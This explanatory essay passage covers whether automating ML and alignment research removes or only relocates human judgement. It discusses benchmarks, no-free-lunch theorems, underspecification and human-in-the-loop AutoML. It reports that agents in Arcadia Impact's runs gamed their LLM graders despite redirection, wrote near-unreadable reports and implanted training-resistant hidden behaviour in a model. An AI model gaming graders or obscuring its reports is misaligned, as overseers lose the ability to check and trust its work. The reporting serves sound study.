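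Baig, Joren and Benton tried to measure this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026. Models have to pick which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with the preferred answer about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

The benchmark measures agreement with people's opinions, since nobody carried out the proposed projects. At first, a researcher's preference matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a clear gap between the two scores. Before the discussion, the researchers had only about six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted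 that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Models are evidently poor at predicting what safety researchers like, but they might still choose projects that turn out well.

### Goals that nobody can score reliably

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People need to find scores, data and models that let agents make progress without overfitting. Anthropic says it chose a problem with one objective score, and that most alignment problems are less clear-cut.

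Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge less measurable work, such as planning a research project. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes a similar case for automating more testable research first, then using it to help automate conceptual work. But calculating PGR requires correct labels to test the student and to train the copy it is compared with. If nobody can reliably mark a task, researchers won't have those labels and can't use PGR to tell whether a method has worked.

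This is close to the main criticism in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a new model's safety. Agents learn to produce work reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

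Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that many results share. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be at least 5%. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions. A reply to Leike's essay argues that judgement cannot be checked as a separate stage, because an agent also uses it in routine work, such as deciding which results to plot.

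Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks of this kind, despite working on them for much of 2025. Later tests have also gone badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

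The research group Arcadia Impact describes three attempts to automate alignment research in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In the most open-ended one, agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions and present it in a blog post, which language models graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents were gaming the graders instead, and went back to it each time Arcadia Impact's researchers tried to redirect them. The same thing happened in a second run with a different model. Arcadia Impact suspects that setting the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this.

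In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer measure improvement. They then designed harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. Bowkis and colleagues had warned against letting agents design their own measures, because a flaw in a measure would spread to all the research that relied on it. Arcadia's researchers judged the result correct and useful, but it was difficult to check because the agents' reports had become almost impossible to understand.

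## Is human judgement removed or moved? The arguments

When the original test became too easy, Arcadia's agents designed harder ones. But people had set the goal and had to judge whether the final result was any good. Those who think automation only moves human judgement can point to these two choices, while those who think automation removes it can point to everything in between, including the tests.

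### The regress

An outer loop needs a meta-objective, a task distribution, a search space and an acceptance test. A second outer loop could choose these, but it would need its own set. However many loops people add, no loop chooses the specification of the last one.

This regress may be harmless for numerical settings. Chandra and colleagues stacked optimisers and found that each added level made the results less sensitive to the starting values. If the setting at the top hardly matters, nobody has to choose it carefully.

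The same escape doesn't work for goals. In the worked example with a shallow bowl and a steep one, p was the shallow task's share of the score, M. Suppose the designer lets the computer choose both p and the learning rate, h, to minimise M. The score falls to zero at p = 1 and h = 1, where the steep task no longer counts, and at p = 0 and h = 1/4, where the shallow one no longer counts. The first solution raises the steep task's loss from 2 to 18. To rule out such answers, the designer needs a separate score for p, which would have to express how much each task matters, as p was meant to do.

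### Is anything conserved?

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) turns this kind of argument into a principle, which it first calls "conservation of tuning effort" and later "conservation of tuning burden". The principle says that any decision a person doesn't make comes from a default or a search, so "no decision is truly absent". By Kriuk's count, a system with 50 settings, 48 of them library defaults, still has 50 values that people chose. The work is an independent monograph by one author and reports no experiments.

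A conservation law requires some quantity to stay constant, but automation can reduce the number of decisions people make. Suppose a team sets five hyperparameters by hand for each of 1,000 tasks, which takes 5,000 decisions. If the team instead builds a tuning program with 20 settings and uses it for every task, it makes only 20. Kriuk concedes that the total often falls like this. Hours of work aren't conserved either, since someone who uses Adam's default settings doesn't have to repeat Kingma and Ba's experiments.

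To compare systems fairly, Kriuk proposes minimising

Φ(system) + λ·Φ(design procedure),

where Φ is a weighted count of settings and λ determines how much the designers' own choices matter. The monograph recommends a λ near zero for a system with a single use, and near or above one for a system with many. If the aim is to measure labour, this seems backwards, because a design that serves a thousand tasks spreads its cost over all of them. And someone has to choose λ and the weights.

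Kriuk also has to stop tracing choices back at some point, and treats those that researchers made over past decades as shared background. This is reasonable when comparing two systems, but it leaves much human judgement uncounted. The remaining claim, that every setting gets its value from somewhere, is true but doesn't show how much judgement is left.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

A mathematical argument for the same side starts from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider a finite set of points to try, such as candidate learning rates, and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, f, assigns a score to every point. A search algorithm, a, looks at the points tried so far and their scores, then picks a new point. Their first theorem states that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

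Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible problem f, m is the number of different points tried, and d is any particular sequence of scores. With every problem weighted equally, all algorithms therefore have the same average performance, however one measures performance from the scores. Random search does as well as any other method.

A case with three learning rates is small enough to check by hand. Each rate either works or fails, so there are eight possible problems. Two algorithms are each allowed to try two rates, starting with the first. The plain algorithm always tries the second rate next. The skipping algorithm tries the second if the first worked and the third if it failed, on the assumption that neighbouring rates behave alike.

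| Problems | Plain algorithm finds a rate that works | Skipping algorithm finds a rate that works |
|---|---|---|
| First two rates behave alike (4 problems) | 2 | 3 |
| First two rates behave differently (4 problems) | 4 | 3 |
| All 8 problems | 6 | 6 |

The skipping algorithm does better where neighbouring rates tend to behave alike, and it loses exactly as much on the other problems. When all problems are weighted equally, the scores seen so far carry no information about untried points, so no algorithm can benefit from those scores.

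Wolpert and Macready agree that real training problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. But people often overlook their warning that the existence of some pattern in real problems does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to suit the pattern that is actually there.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that the tie holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the scores among the points always produces another problem in the set. The four problems in the table's first row fail this test. If the first two rates work and the third fails, swapping the last two scores gives a problem outside the row, in which the first two rates behave differently. Very few possible sets pass the test, and Igel and Toussaint think the sets people meet in practice are unlikely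 to.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that an outer loop still needs assumptions even if it learns from experience which methods work. He imagines two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's have usually beaten Professor Jones's, but without an assumption about which problems will come next, nobody can conclude that they will keep doing so. He also shows that, averaged over all possible worlds, choosing the method with the *worst* result on held-out data succeeds as often as choosing the best. Every outer loop that compares candidates on validation data therefore assumes that better results on that data predict better results on new data.

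This argument soundly shows that automation needs assumptions, but not that it needs people. An expert who picks a learning rate by intuition is also an algorithm in the theorem's sense, and does no better than an automated method on average over all problems. An outer loop may also need only an assumption that nobody would dispute. Wolpert observes that scientists argue about almost every explicit assumption, such as a preference for simple theories, but nobody objects to testing on held-out data, even though he says the assumption behind that practice is very hard to write down.

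### Equal scores, different models

Even with suitable assumptions, a score may not settle the choice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere.

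Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak and in the second less than 5%. A computer that fits β and D to early data will return one such pair, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D determined which.

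They also tested the idea on real data, with 1,000 genetic models that predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of them. The models were about equally accurate on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between the models' accuracy rankings on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for selecting variants did slightly better than random selection on the British data and no better on the rest.

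Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the best-scoring model is the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the labels, so a better search would have found them sooner. In an underspecified problem, a good model may be among the top scorers, but the score doesn't distinguish it from the others.

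How a large neural network behaves can depend on something as trivial as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seeds, and all the copies scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary accuracy test. But in models for images, medical scans, language and health records, they found that such copies could differ on tests of specific behaviour. They warn that a learning-rate schedule chosen only because it trains well can also affect how a model behaves in use.

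Pascanu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about update rules in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argue that the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution a network learns, as well as how fast it learns, and they want researchers to design optimisers with this in mind instead of judging them only by speed. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that networks trained on noisy financial data with different optimisers learned different functions, even though their test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

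The problem varies in severity. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found them highly consistent apart from some outliers. However, it kept the optimiser fixed and varied only the seed, which sets the starting weights and data order. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that lower validation loss generally went with higher accuracy on other tests, although the two rankings did not match exactly. Loss is therefore a useful guide when the differences are large. Underspecification matters most when candidates are nearly tied, which is common near the end of a long search.

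Underspecification also complicates the claim that judgement is only moved. If the random seed determines how a model treats patients from another population, no person made that choice at any level. People can make the choice themselves by adding tests for the behaviour they want, but a person or an agent has to think of those tests. D'Amour and colleagues think adding them need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

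### Making one choice for thousands of runs

The case that automation removes judgement can start with ordinary training. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020), in *AutonoML*, recall that computers adjusting a model's parameters without human help was novel enough in the 1950s to give machine learning its name. People don't now say that someone who picks a loss function has chosen the weights of a four-billion-parameter model. If they did, "judgement only moves" would be true of every machine that follows an instruction, and the phrase would mean very little.

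With an outer loop, one set of human choices can shape the training settings for thousands of runs, most of them by people who know nothing about how those choices were made. For example, once researchers had frozen DiscoRL's meta-network, other people could use it to train new agents without designing an update rule.

A poor choice built into a shared tuning program affects every project that uses the program, whereas a poor learning rate chosen by hand spoils only one. So the people who make the remaining choices have more influence than before, even though there are fewer choices.

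### Replacing intuition with data

Some of those choices can come from data, with a mathematical guarantee. In an approach called data-driven algorithm design, the designer treats whole training problems as examples. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, assume that tasks arrive at random from some fixed but unknown distribution. The designer collects N of them and picks the hyperparameters with the lowest average loss. A standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, these settings will be within ε of the best possible average on new tasks if N is at least of the order of

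(H²/ε²)·(P + log(1/δ)).

H is an upper limit on the loss. P, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexibly the hyperparameters can produce different patterns of high and low loss across tasks. Halving ε requires four times as many tasks. Proving that P is finite is the difficult part, because a tiny change in a hyperparameter can make the trained model jump to a different solution. Earlier general results for problems of this kind covered a single hyperparameter and assumed that the training and validation losses were the same. Le and colleagues extend them to several hyperparameters and a separate validation loss.

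The designer needs no intuition about which settings work well, and the guarantee holds for any distribution of tasks. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. VeLO did badly on models much larger than those in its meta-training, where no guarantee of this kind would have applied. The guarantee also covers only how the chosen settings compare with others in the same search space, on the loss that the designer picked.

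In their theory, Le and colleagues also assume that if several models tie for the lowest training loss, training returns the one with the best validation loss. Real training may not do this, because a large neural network has many nearly equal solutions, and the one training returns may depend on the optimiser or the seed.

### The expectation that learning will win

Two essays from 2019 make a broader prediction. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers tried to build in their own understanding of the problem, but general methods that used growing computing power eventually did better. He singled out search and learning as the methods that benefit most from more computation.

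Jeff Clune applied similar reasoning to building AI. His proposed "AI-generating algorithms" would learn the network's architecture, learn the learning algorithm, and generate the training environments. The third part is the boldest because it would automate the task distribution, which people chose in most of the outer loops described so far.

Both sides can cite results since then. DiscoRL's learned rule beat hand-designed ones on Atari. But for training language models, the hand-designed optimiser Muon has done better than Lion, which was found by automated search. Sutton's argument is about the long run, so a few years of hand-designed successes don't refute it.

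In Sutton's examples, everyone already agreed that success meant winning the game, transcribing the words or recognising the object. The examples are good evidence that learned methods can displace designed ones once the aim is clear, but much weaker evidence about who or what will choose the aim.

### Choices with a right answer

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of choice as one. Some choices have a right answer once the goal is fixed. In the worked example, if both tasks have equal shares, the best learning rate is 17/65, and someone who prefers 0.5 has made a mistake. But the shares are part of the goal, and no calculation on the two bowls could settle whether they *should* be equal.

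A practical way to tell goals from means is to ask whether an experiment could prove a choice wrong without changing what anyone wants. By this test, many choices that look like goals are means. Scoring a run after 100 steps seems to be part of the objective, but Wu and colleagues could show that it was a poor choice because the designer cared about the end of training. Search spaces, which Kasimbeg and colleagues see as human intuition in another form, are also means, because an outer loop can in principle find whether a wider or narrower range is better for a given goal and budget.

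This leaves less for people to decide than the regress suggests, but what is left can be important. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a geometric mean so that agents could not ignore any one benchmark. They did this partly to guard against reward hacking, which experiments can study, but they were also deciding that a large improvement in one behaviour should not make up for none in another. Another team could have weighed the behaviours differently without making an error.

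### Keeping people in the process

The distinction assumes that people know their goal before the search begins, but often they don't. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that practitioners may discover constraints and preferences only when they see intermediate results. For example, someone might not realise they need an explainable model until the search returns an accurate one that nobody can explain.

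Lindauer and colleagues, who work on automated machine learning, criticise their field for building systems that take one request and return one model. Most of these systems optimise predictive accuracy, but users may also care about fairness, robustness or understanding their data. The researchers want tools that explain their choices, accept expert knowledge and let users change the search as they learn. They think a good system should use both people and automated search because their strengths are complementary.

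In one user study, participants avoided automated tools for high-stakes projects because they could not understand what the tools did. In another, users wanted to change the search space based on earlier results. These studies are good evidence about what people want, but they don't show that human involvement produces better models. A person may narrow a search to familiar settings and miss better ones.

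Others want to minimise human involvement. Kedziora and colleagues describe an ideal system that needs people only to set up the task and supply expert knowledge, though they accept that society has to debate how much autonomy is appropriate. Kriuk goes further and treats every setting left to the user as a sign that the system is incomplete.

Another practical objection is that involving people takes up time that automation was supposed to save. Lindauer and colleagues reply that expert knowledge can make up for that time by making the search more efficient. That is plausible when an expert can rule out thousands of useless trials. But a language model can also help in this way, as one did in Ferreira and colleagues' Centaur by supplying practical knowledge that the search program lacked. The stronger argument for involving people is that their preferences may still be forming, and a language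 model can only guess at those.

### Writing a specification and answering for it

The regress implies that something must specify the outermost loop, but it doesn't follow that a person must. Karpathy said that AI wrote 90% of autoresearch's instruction file, and Arcadia's agents wrote their own tests. Wen, Qiu and colleagues see evaluation design as the new bottleneck in alignment research, but agents may take over part of that too. A user could give an agent a one-line request and let it choose the score, the tasks and the acceptance test.

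The agent would fill the gaps with preferences it had learned in training, from text that people wrote and answers that people rated. So its choices would still derive from human judgement, as a default does, but nobody would have applied that judgement to this case.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to train a model that flags urgent scans. The agent decides that missing an urgent case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, builds a test on that basis and delivers a model that passes. If the model misses a tumour, the patient will expect an explanation from the hospital, not the agent. The hospital is answerable for that weighting even if nobody there knew about it.

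Being responsible for a result is therefore poor evidence that a person exercised judgement. A manager can approve a specification without reading it and still be responsible for what follows. To exercise judgement, the manager would have to understand the factor of ten, see what a different factor would change, and be able to reject the one proposed. This could take far less time than writing the specification, but only if the agent explains its work clearly. Arcadia's researchers found their agents' reports almost impossible to understand, and a hospital that received similar reports might not know what it had approved.
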